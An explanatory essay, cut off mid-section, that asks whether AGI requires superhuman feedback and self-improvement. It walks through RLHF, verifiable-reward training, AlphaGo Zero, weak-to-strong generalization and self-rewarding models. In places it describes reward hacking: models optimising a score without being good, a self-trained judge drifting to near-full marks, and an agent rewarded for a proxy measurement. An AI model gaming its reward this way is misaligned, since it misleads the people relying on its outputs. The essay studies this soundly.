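# Does the road to artificial general intelligence run through superhuman feedback and self-improvement?

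## The claim and the training methods it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers think AI will reach it by training on feedback better than human judgment and by improving itself. Others think today's training only brings out or recombines what a model has already absorbed from human data. They disagree largely about what a few training methods do to a model.

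### Pretraining and the base model

A large language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers feed it a vast body of writing as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token which really came next gets more probability. The measure of error is the loss:

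loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | all earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the true token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Pretraining loss is this average on text the model has not seen, and lower is better.

This training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about senators, gambling legislation and calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. It had the relevant knowledge but did not respond as an assistant would. Developers usually begin to teach that behavior with instruction fine-tuning,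 which is more next-token training, this time on examples of questions with good answers.

### Learning from human ratings

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. For a language model, the action is usually a whole answer, and the hard part is finding a way to score it.

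Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the number from people, indirectly. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a score r, such that differences in score match the raters' choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, there is a 73% chance that raters prefer A, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Later systems followed the method of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which in 2022 used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

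The training objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty is necessary because the score only approximates what people want. A model trained hard enough to maximize the score will find answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking.

### Learning from answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker. If a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a few lines of code can check whether its final answer is 77. For a programming task, the checker runs the model's program against a set of tests. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

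A common way to turn those ones and zeros into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question several times, and the rule grades each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54.) The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers, in proportion to +1.73, and lowers that of the tokens in the other six. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model.

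| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to punish |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when correct answers are rare. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. As Lambert describes, many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

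The zero row matters for the wider argument. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has about a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of sixteen. If it succeeds once in ten thousand tries, the chance is under 0.2%. The method can therefore only reinforce solutions the model already finds occasionally, and sceptics base their argument on this limit. The reply is that practice on easier problems can raise the odds on harder ones, so a problem that yields no successes today may yield some later.

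DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the historical example. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training it from a base model without instruction fine-tuning, and rewarding only correct final answers and a required format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million answers. Many were thousands of tokens long, far more text than any team of raters could read. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the model's answers grew longer and it increasingly rechecked its own steps without having been shown how.

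It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and stayed weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the follow-up model, R1, DeepSeek added curated examples and reward models for helpfulness and safety. In the last round of training, it used the preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. The checker had remained reliable for 10,400 steps. This suggests that the checker can be used for longer training than the preference-based rewards, but not that either is more accurate than human judgment.

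### Five premises

The argument that the road to AGI runs through superhuman feedback and self-improvement has five premises. People who reject the conclusion often reject different premises.

1. *Human feedback limits the learner.* Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that an agent cannot discover strategies that its human raters fail to appreciate. Their target is prejudgment, where an expert approves a plan before anyone has seen the results. They add a thought experiment: an agent that learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it.

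2. *Better signals exist, or people can build them.* Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, meaning measured consequences such as exam results, a material's tensile strength or a user's resting heart rate. A person can be the source of one. Someone who reports that a cake tasted good is supplying a consequence, whereas an expert who approves the recipe is guessing at one. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, arrange the options on a five-level ladder, from human verdicts on each answer up to a loop in which model, rewards and tasks develop together. They stress that the ladder tracks how much of the work people still do, not how reliable the result is. An automatic signal may be cheaper than human judgment without being any better.

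3. *Training on such signals creates ability that was not there.* Silver and Sutton point to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which found new strategies for chess and Go. Whether RLVR does anything comparable for language models, or only makes existing skills more dependable, is in dispute.

4. *The gains compound.* In GRPO the model's own answers are the training material, so RLVR is already self-improvement in a modest sense. The premise asks for more: each round must make the next one productive, with no early plateau. Its strongest form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

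5. *The gains extend to general ability.* Skill at competition mathematics has to carry over to law, management and prose, or those fields need good signals of their own. R1-Zero's weak writing is a small piece of evidence against easy transfer, from a run whose rewards covered only mathematics, code and logic.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The claim that the road to AGI "runs through" these methods can mean that they are necessary to reach AGI or that they are sufficient. Neither reading implies the other, and more of the premises support one than the other.

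Sufficiency needs premises 2 to 5 but not premise 1. If better signals exist, create new ability, compound and spread, then AGI follows, even if patient human rating would also have reached it. Necessity depends on premise 1, but premise 1 is not enough to establish it. Human feedback might limit a learner only at a point above AGI, or something else, such as much larger pretraining, might lift the limit. An AGI built from human text and human ratings alone would refute necessity but not sufficiency. If a long, well-funded programme of reinforcement learning stalled, that would refute only sufficiency.

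Advocates move between the necessity and sufficiency versions of the claim. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that grade their own answers, states the necessity version outright, saying that to get superhuman agents, "future models require superhuman feedback". Silver and Sutton offer both versions, with hedges. They write that imitating people "likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence on many important tasks. They also cite an argument that even a single reward signal, "optimised with great effectiveness", may be enough for broad intelligence, because a simple goal in a complex world demands many skills. That argument depends mostly on how effective the optimization is. It shows that a near-perfect optimizer would need broad skills, but not that any training method now available would find them.

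### What counts as general intelligence

Both quotations are about *superhuman* systems, but AGI in the sense used here only has to match skilled people. If human feedback caps a learner at the level of the best human judges, a system that reached that cap in every field would already be AGI. Premise 1 therefore bears heavily on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people, but supports necessity for AGI only if the cap is below the level of the best judges. It might be, since the raters whom companies can hire in bulk are seldom the best in their field, and nobody can easily rate a year-long project. But that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Silver and Sutton grant that imitation can reproduce many human capabilities "to a competent level".

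*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by a Google DeepMind researcher, puts the break in a similar place. It lists recursive self-improvement as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling up models and data, shifts to new technical paradigms, and better coordination among agents. In this account, self-improvement need not play a role before AGI arrives.

Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it must keep learning. If AGI means a high score across nearly all tasks, a model with fixed parameters could qualify. If it must go on learning from its own experience, as people do, such a model would not qualify however well it scored. RLHF and RLVR as described above would then not be enough, since both change the model only during training.

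### Who denies which premise

The claim's fullest supporters come from research on game-playing AI and reject none of the five premises. David Silver's startup Ineffable Intelligence, for example, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. The company is worth $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

The elicitation camp rejects premise 3, that training creates new ability, and holds that training after pretraining only draws out abilities the base model already had. Lambert presents this view with some sympathy but limits it to training that uses relatively little compute. The reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, and reinforcement learning's share of compute has since grown at the leading companies. Conclusions from runs of R1's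 size may not hold for much larger ones.

Believers in scale deny that premise 1 is an obstacle to AGI, because they expect larger models and more data to produce it anyway. Those who expect bottlenecks deny premise 4, that gains compound, because they think each improvement needs more computing and more experiments than the one before. Sceptics about transfer deny premise 5 and expect the gains to be limited to tasks whose results can be checked. Yang and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the programme, concede part of this point, since creative writing and long agent tasks may have several good outcomes and no exact test.

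A continual-learning camp, which also includes Richard Sutton, accepts that human data is a limit but denies premise 5 for any system that stops learning once its training ends. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed, co-founders of Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake." They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep revising what it knows. Sutton estimates that today's language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

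## Superhuman feedback: what makes a training signal better than human judgment

Superhuman feedback is a training signal that ranks outputs more accurately than the best available human judges could. Premise 1 implies that a learner needs such a signal to go far beyond people, and premise 2 holds that such signals exist or that people can build them. To measure accuracy, take pairs of outputs A and B that the learner really produces, one of which is better for the purpose at hand:

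accuracy of a signal = P(the signal prefers the better of A and B)

The signal is superhuman if its accuracy exceeds that of every available judge, given the time and tools the judge would really have.

Accuracy in this sense depends on who is learning. A club chess player can rank a beginner's moves well, but may do no better than chance at ranking two moves that grandmasters disagree about. Human feedback can therefore be excellent early in training and useless later. Accuracy also depends on the purpose. A fitness tracker may count heartbeats better than a doctor, but if the goal is health, its accuracy as a training signal depends on how often a lower heart rate means a healthier person.

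Feedback is not superhuman just because it is cheaper or more plentiful. For example, DeepSeek's checker marked R1-Zero's answers mostly by comparing final results with known correct ones. A teacher with an answer key would have given the same marks, but far more slowly.

Superhuman performance is a separate property, which belongs to the learner rather than the training signal. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognize checkmate, so a human referee could supply exactly the reward that a chess program learns from. Programs that learn from this reward play far better than any person. But the referee can't reliably say whether the move played at move 20 will win, because judging the steps towards an outcome can be harder than judging the outcome itself.

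### Where better signals come from

| Source | Examples | Errors it avoids | Errors it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and proof checkers | Score of a finished game, check of a formal proof | Slips in long or intricate work | Silent on anything nobody has formalized |
| Consequences in the world | Exam results, strength of a material | Wrong predictions about what will work | Noise, delay, and gaps between the measurement and the goal |
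| Pooled or AI-assisted human judgment | Majority votes, a rater who reads a model's critique | Mistakes that raters do not share, or that the critique exposes | Mistakes that raters share, or that the critique argues for |
| Learned judges | Reward models, language models that grade answers | Fatigue and inconsistency | Biases in whatever the judge learned from |

Proof checkers are the clearest example of superhuman feedback outside games. A mathematician can check one line of a proof as well as a program can, but over thousands of lines people get tired and miss errors. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof system. The checker determines only whether a proof is valid, so a person or another system has to decide whether the theorem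 was worth proving.

Whether a learned judge is more accurate than people depends on what it learned from. A reward model trained on thousands of raters' choices can average out individual mistakes, so it may be more accurate than any one rater. But it can't correct mistakes that all the raters make, because its data contains no information about them. Game results do contain information about shared mistakes, so a network that learns from those results can become a better judge of positions than any person.

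### Does a superhuman agent need a superhuman judge?

Yuan and colleagues say that superhuman agents require superhuman feedback, and they see two limits in RLHF. The reward model learns from human preferences, which may be "bottlenecked by human performance level", and it then stays frozen while the language model improves. Developers can address the second limit by collecting new ratings, though Yuan and colleagues instead let the model grade itself. The first limit is more serious, but "performance" is the wrong word for it, because the reward model depends on how well people judge answers, and many people can recognize a better answer than they could write.

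This difference between judging and producing is called the generation-verification gap. To see how training can use it, suppose one in ten of a model's answers is good. A judge accepts 90% of the good answers and mistakenly accepts 10% of the bad ones. Half of the accepted answers are then good (0.09 against 0.09). If a second judge with independent errors must also approve, 90% are good (0.081 against 0.009). Training on the accepted answers raises the model's success rate, and the next round starts from that higher rate. The judges don't need to be able to write good answers themselves, but the process stops working when they can no longer tell good answers from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of judging a million lines of extremely complicated code.

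Pooling judgments also helps when the judges make their mistakes independently. If 25 such judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With 1,001 judges who are each right only 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. Shared mistakes limit this gain. Suppose a common misconception makes all 25 judges wrong on a fifth of the questions, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right on only about 80% of questions, and adding judges with the same misconception can't raise that above 80%.

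Training a model to imitate many people can have the same effect as such a vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models only on records of chess games by human players below a chosen rating. The models saw moves and results, but no ratings or rules. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500, higher than any player they had learned from.

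They did so only at low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable move instead of sampling from the whole range. A perfect imitator of k players picks each player's style 1/k of the time, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best. Always choosing the most probable move is a majority vote, which removes blunders that only a few players would make. Low temperature raised the 1,000-rated model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions.

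The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. The stronger players' moves were less varied, which fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

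Voting is only one way to outdo one's sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, separate three, and tested them on invented facts so that the model could not have known the answers beforehand:

- *Denoising* is the vote. With 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the trained model answered over 80% correctly. The wrong answers were scattered, so the right one was usually the most common even though most experts were wrong.
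- *Selection* works when people write mostly about what they know. A model that learns law mainly from lawyers and medicine mainly from doctors covers more than either, even if laypeople share misconceptions about both.
- *Generalization* joins facts that no single expert holds together. If one expert knows where a person was born and another knows which country that town is in, the model may be able to name the country of birth.

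Selecting the right experts for each skill matters most for AGI, because AGI requires breadth. No person is skilled at everything, so a model that learned each skill from ordinary human experts could still be superhuman in breadth.

### Weak teachers and strong students

A learner may also ignore some of its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this at OpenAI by letting small models stand in for people and large ones for future AI. They trained a weak teacher on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger pretrained model on those imperfect labels. They then compared the student with a copy of the strong model that had learned from correct labels:

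gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always beat their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for staying confident in its own answers where they contradicted the teacher's. On chess puzzles, the figure was close to zero with the weakest teachers and could pass 40% when teacher and student were closer in strength. It was only about 10% in reward modeling, which is the task closest to premise 1 because it is the step of RLHF that turns human judgments into a training signal.

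Burns and colleagues explain the gains as elicitation, meaning that the teacher points the student to a task it can already do rather than giving it a new ability. They also caution that the student's pretraining text already contained human-level work on these tasks, whereas it would contain no such examples of a superhuman skill. Large students also began to copy their teachers' errors before finishing one pass through the data.

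Later work has made these limits more exact. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of intermediate versions of two families of language models and found that students surpass their teachers only once pretraining has gone far enough. They also analyze a simplified model. Let d be the student's distance from the truth, μ the strength of the pull towards the truth and φ the size of the teacher's bias. Near the truth, the combined pull is at least

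μd² − φd

This is positive only while d is greater than φ/μ. The student is sure to improve until d falls to that value, after which the teacher's bias can cancel the pull. More labels from the same teacher do not shrink φ. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different framework, where training on biased labels does not converge on the right answer however much data there is.

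Students also do worse when the new examples differ from those the teacher knew. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the basic method then often produces a student that performs worse than its teachers. Their method uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead learns which of a teacher's labels to trust, since labels that are both confident and wrong can derail the student's training. Human raters would face the same kind of shift with superhuman work, which would be unlike anything they had judged before.

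*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports the highest score. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another of their methods failed on code. When the team tried one of the stronger methods on a production model, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

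That 97% is weaker support for human supervision than it looks. The students learned from weak labels, but the agents chose among methods by submitting predictions, as often as they liked, and seeing a score based on the correct labels. A truly superhuman task would have no correct labels for scoring. The result shows that the strong model already had nearly all the needed ability, and that a search guided by those scores could find a way to bring it out.

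AI-assisted judging aims to improve the judge. One model can criticize another's answer, or split a long problem into parts small enough for a person to check. This should help whenever a flaw is easier to see once someone has pointed it out. The methods that Wen and colleagues' human researchers tuned included one that trained the strong model to write critiques for the weak teacher. It recovered at most 23% of the gap on chat preferences. But that teacher had only half a billion parameters, and a human expert would get more out of a good critique.

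### What is left of the premise

A learner trained on human feedback can surpass the people who give it. People can select answers they could not write, and some of their errors are removed by pooling their judgments or by using them to train a well-pretrained model. The learner is limited by mistakes that the judges share and that it can pick up. Once its outputs differ mainly in ways that people consistently misjudge, more feedback of the same kind makes it worse.

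Passing that limit takes information from outside the judges' opinions. Yuan and colleagues' wording is too strong, because that information need not come from a judge more accurate than people. It is enough for a person to report who won a game or whether a bridge stood. The limit also doesn't by itself keep a system short of AGI, since skilled people also make the mistakes that the best judges all share.

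### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go and chess show how far a program can get when it learns from the results of games instead of human judgment. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human games altogether in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began by playing random moves.

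Its neural network looks at a position and gives two outputs: a probability p for each possible move, and a value v that estimates who will win. Before each move, the program also runs a search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation steps down through possible continuations, always taking the move with the highest

Q + U, where U grows with p and shrinks with N

Here Q is the average value found so far after that move and N is how often the search has already tried it. The search therefore begins with moves the network favors and shifts towards those that turn out well. The share of visits each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

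loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large parameters

The first term makes the value a better forecast of the result, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards the search's.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds a strong reply to A a few moves ahead, and it ends with 200 visits to A, 1,300 to B and 100 to C. The training target is each move's share of the visits, or 12.5%, 81.25% and 6.25%. This target is better than the network's own probabilities because the search examined later positions before choosing. The network learns to favor B without searching, so the next search starts from a stronger player and can look further ahead. Training on the game's result, z, keeps the program from reinforcing its own mistakes. If it overrates a kind of position, it loses games from it, and its value estimate for such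 positions falls.

DeepMind measured the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Program | Human games used in training? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes, to start with | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

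The last two rows show that the search is 2,130 points stronger than the network that guides it. That difference implies odds of about 200,000 to 1 in the search's favor, if the rating scale holds for a gap that large. No human teacher could correct a professional-level player that well on every move.

A first version of AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The version in the table trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. These programs differ in design as well as data, so a fairer test of human data is a network with AlphaGo Zero's design that DeepMind trained to predict expert moves. This network became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting what professionals would play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. This is evidence that imitating people limits a program,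 but only indirect evidence that relying on their ratings does. Human data also did no lasting harm as a starting point, since AlphaGo Master began from it and won 60–0 against top professionals.

AlphaGo Zero also illustrates the shared misjudgments that pooling cannot remove. It discovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, used them for a while, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. Raters who relied on established theory would have had little reason to reward the new variations.

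DeepMind extended the method to other games with AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used one algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network trained for each. AlphaZero passed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialized chips to generate games. It won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo, winning 90 games and losing eight.

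The rules of a game make this easy in several ways. They give an exact score, so the reward matches the goal. They let the program work out what any move leads to without playing it, which the search needs in order to look ahead. Games are also quick to play. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, about 1,360 a second. The opponent is always as strong as the learner, so the learner keeps both winning and losing. A language model that practices on a fixed set of problems isn't guaranteed a mix of successes and failures, and in GRPO it learns nothing from problems it always fails.

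Even in Go, human scoring is ambiguous if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory, so DeepMind trained with a version of the rules that a computer can apply to any final board. Like Go, proof checkers give an exact score and make attempts easy to repeat, but they do not supply problems of the right difficulty. Most professional work has none of these three advantages.

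### The "era of experience"

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by Silver and Sutton, proposes applying AlphaZero's way of learning to open-ended problems. It divides recent AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, agents discovered things for themselves but could not move beyond closed games to open-ended problems. In the era of human data, language models became general but lost the "ability to self-discover" knowledge. The era of experience is meant to combine this generality with self-discovery.

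Its agents would operate in *streams* that continue for years, whereas today's language models mostly answer a request and carry little or nothing over to the next. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and activity for months and change its advice according to what had helped. Long streams matter for feedback because they allow time to see an action's consequences. A rater who scores an action today will mark it down if it looks bad, even though it may prove right next year. The agents would also act on the world directly, through software and instruments, and might learn to reason in forms unlike human language.

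The rewards would be based on measured consequences. Silver and Sutton write that relying on experts' prejudgment instead usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling". The evidence on shared errors supports the idea of a ceiling, but one that is impenetrable only for mistakes that raters have in common.

Their second argument against relying on human data is that it is running out. In 2025 they wrote that AI had used up, or soon would use up, most of the sources that could improve a strong agent, and that progress from human data alone was slowing. This forecast about pretraining is separate from the argument about raters, because human ratings would contain the same mistakes even if pretraining kept improving for years.

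Sutton's complaint that language models lack a ground truth follows from the same view. In pretraining, the correct answer is whatever someone wrote next, and in RLHF it is whatever a rater preferred. Neither method checks whether a statement is true or a plan would work. Without contact with reality, Silver and Sutton say, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The complaint is fair for those two methods but weaker against RLVR, where a program that looks plausible can still fail its tests. Silver and Sutton count such training as a sign that the new era has begun.

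The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces Sutton's position to his 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" that general methods with massive computing power beat systems built on human insight. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports his prediction that people will look back on language models as a "momentary fixation of the world". According to Physics World, Silver said at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that supplying existing human knowledge does not answer "the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn for itself. That may be so, but it is a claim about what is scientifically interesting, and a system could match skilled people at nearly everything without answering Silver's question.

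*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* agrees that powerful future AI may resemble MuZero, DeepMind's game player that learns its own model of the rules, more than today's language models. But it rejects the suggestion that people already know, even in outline, how to make such agents do what people want. The objection concerns safety, and it also bears on whether grounded rewards count as superhuman feedback, because an exact measurement can still rank outcomes wrongly. For example, a drug that slows the heart lowers a user's resting heart rate without making the user fitter, and an agent rewarded for lowering that rate has no reason to prefer exercise.

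Silver and Sutton foresee this problem. They propose using a neural network as the reward function. It would choose and combine measurements to suit the user's goal, and adjust when the user is dissatisfied. A little human feedback would then guide a great deal of learning from the world. But the reward would again depend on human judgment, because users would decide whether the measurements capture what they wanted. Users would at least be judging results they had experienced, which people do better than predicting them. For slow or hidden effects, such as the risk of a disease decades later, they may judge no better than the expert whose prejudgment the scheme was meant to replace.

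*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog essay, agrees that agents must learn from what happens after training, but objects that Silver and Sutton leave out learning from other people through language. Working scientists learned most of what they know that way. AlphaZero could start from nothing and learn in a few hours because it could play over a thousand games a second, but a drug trial takes years. Silver and Sutton concede that the pace of physical experience may slow AI's self-improvement. When trials are that slow, an agent that starts from what people already know has a large advantage over one that must rediscover everything, so AlphaZero's example applies less well there.

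## Models that grade and train themselves

AlphaZero generated its own games, and the rules of chess determined who won. Most of what people ask of a language model has no such rules for judging the answer, and human ratings are slow and expensive. Several research groups have therefore let a model score its own answers, and some have let it write the problems as well. Both count as self-improvement, which means using a model's own outputs or judgments to train that model or its successor. These experiments are mainly relevant to premise 4, that gains compound, but they also raise the question of how a model can learn from itself at all.

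### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues used one model as both writer and judge, so that the two skills could improve together.

They began with the base model Llama 2 70B and a little human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. A set of 3,200 examples taught the model to follow instructions. Another 1,630 taught it to grade an answer out of five and justify the grade. A model had written these gradings, and the team kept only those that agreed with the human rankings. This training produced the first model, M1. Each later round has four steps:

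1. A model writes new prompts in the style of the human examples. In the main experiment a separate, fixed model did this.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The average is the answer's score.
4. The best and worst answers form a pair, unless their scores tie, and the model trains on the pairs.

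M1's grades produced 3,964 pairs for training M2, and M2's grades produced 6,942 pairs for training M3.

The training method in step 4 is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a winning answer W and a losing answer L, it reduces

loss = −log σ( β log[p(W)/p₀(W)] − β log[p(L)/p₀(L)] )

Here p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the model at the start of the round, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This is the reward model's equation from RLHF with β log(p/p₀) in place of the score r. The loss falls as W becomes more probable relative to L, and β controls how far the model drifts.

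The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning, out of 10 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
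| Writing, humanities and other subjects, out of 10 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, and the judge improved without receiving new grading examples. Premise 4 needs this kind of loop, in which a better judge chooses better training pairs for a better writer. But answers also became more than twice as long, and AI judges tend to favor long answers, so part of the gain may come from length. In a small blind comparison on 50 prompts, Yuan and colleagues agreed with GPT-4 that later models were better. The models improved little at mathematics and reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their training mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better.

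Most of the judge's improvement came from the human-approved grading examples, which raised its accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7% before any self-training. The two rounds of self-training added three more points. Accuracy here means agreement with human rankings, so a perfect score would show only that the judge matched people. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model can give itself superhuman feedback, which was the reason for trying it.

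The gains slowed slightly, with the win rate rising by 5.4 points in the second round and 5.1 in the third. Three rounds are too few to establish a trend, but Yuan and colleagues expect the effect to level off in practice.

### Training the judge as well

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* trained the model to write, and its judging improved only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, which decides which of two gradings of the same answer is more accurate. For each prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct, a much smaller model, wrote seven answers and graded each one eleven times. It then compared pairs of gradings for the answer whose grades varied most, and was trained to prefer the better grading to the worse. To limit verbosity, the team used the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred answer in training.

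Over four rounds, the version with a meta-judge improved its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 39.4%. The original self-rewarding method, with the same length control, reached 35.5%. Its gains slowed from 4.5 points in the third round to 0.6 in the fourth, while the meta-judge version was still gaining four points a round.

However, nothing checked the meta-judge. When it compared two gradings with different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to give higher grades, raising its average from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of five. A judge that gives nearly everything full marks can't separate good answers from better ones. The team trained the judge in only the first two rounds, and its agreement with human rankings rose at first but did not keep rising.

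Later methods give the judge a more reliable training signal. Yang and colleagues describe one, Self-Taught Evaluators, that deliberately constructs a worse answer to each instruction, so the correct verdict is known in advance. The judge then trains only on reasoning that reached that verdict.

### Models that set their own tasks

A model that learns from a fixed set of problems eventually solves most of them and stops learning. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model play two roles, a proposer that invents programming tasks and a solver that attempts them. Every task has three parts: a program, an input and an output. If the program doubles a number and adds three, the input 5 gives 13. The solver may have to

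- predict the output 13 from the program and the input 5 (deduction);
- find an input that gives 13 (abduction); or
- write the program from examples such as 1 → 5 and 2 → 7, and pass further examples that it hasn't seen (induction).

The proposer supplies the program and the input, and Python computes the output. The system discards programs that crash, use risky functions or give different results when run twice. Python also checks the solver's answers, so the proposer can't reward the solver for a wrong one.

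The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate s:

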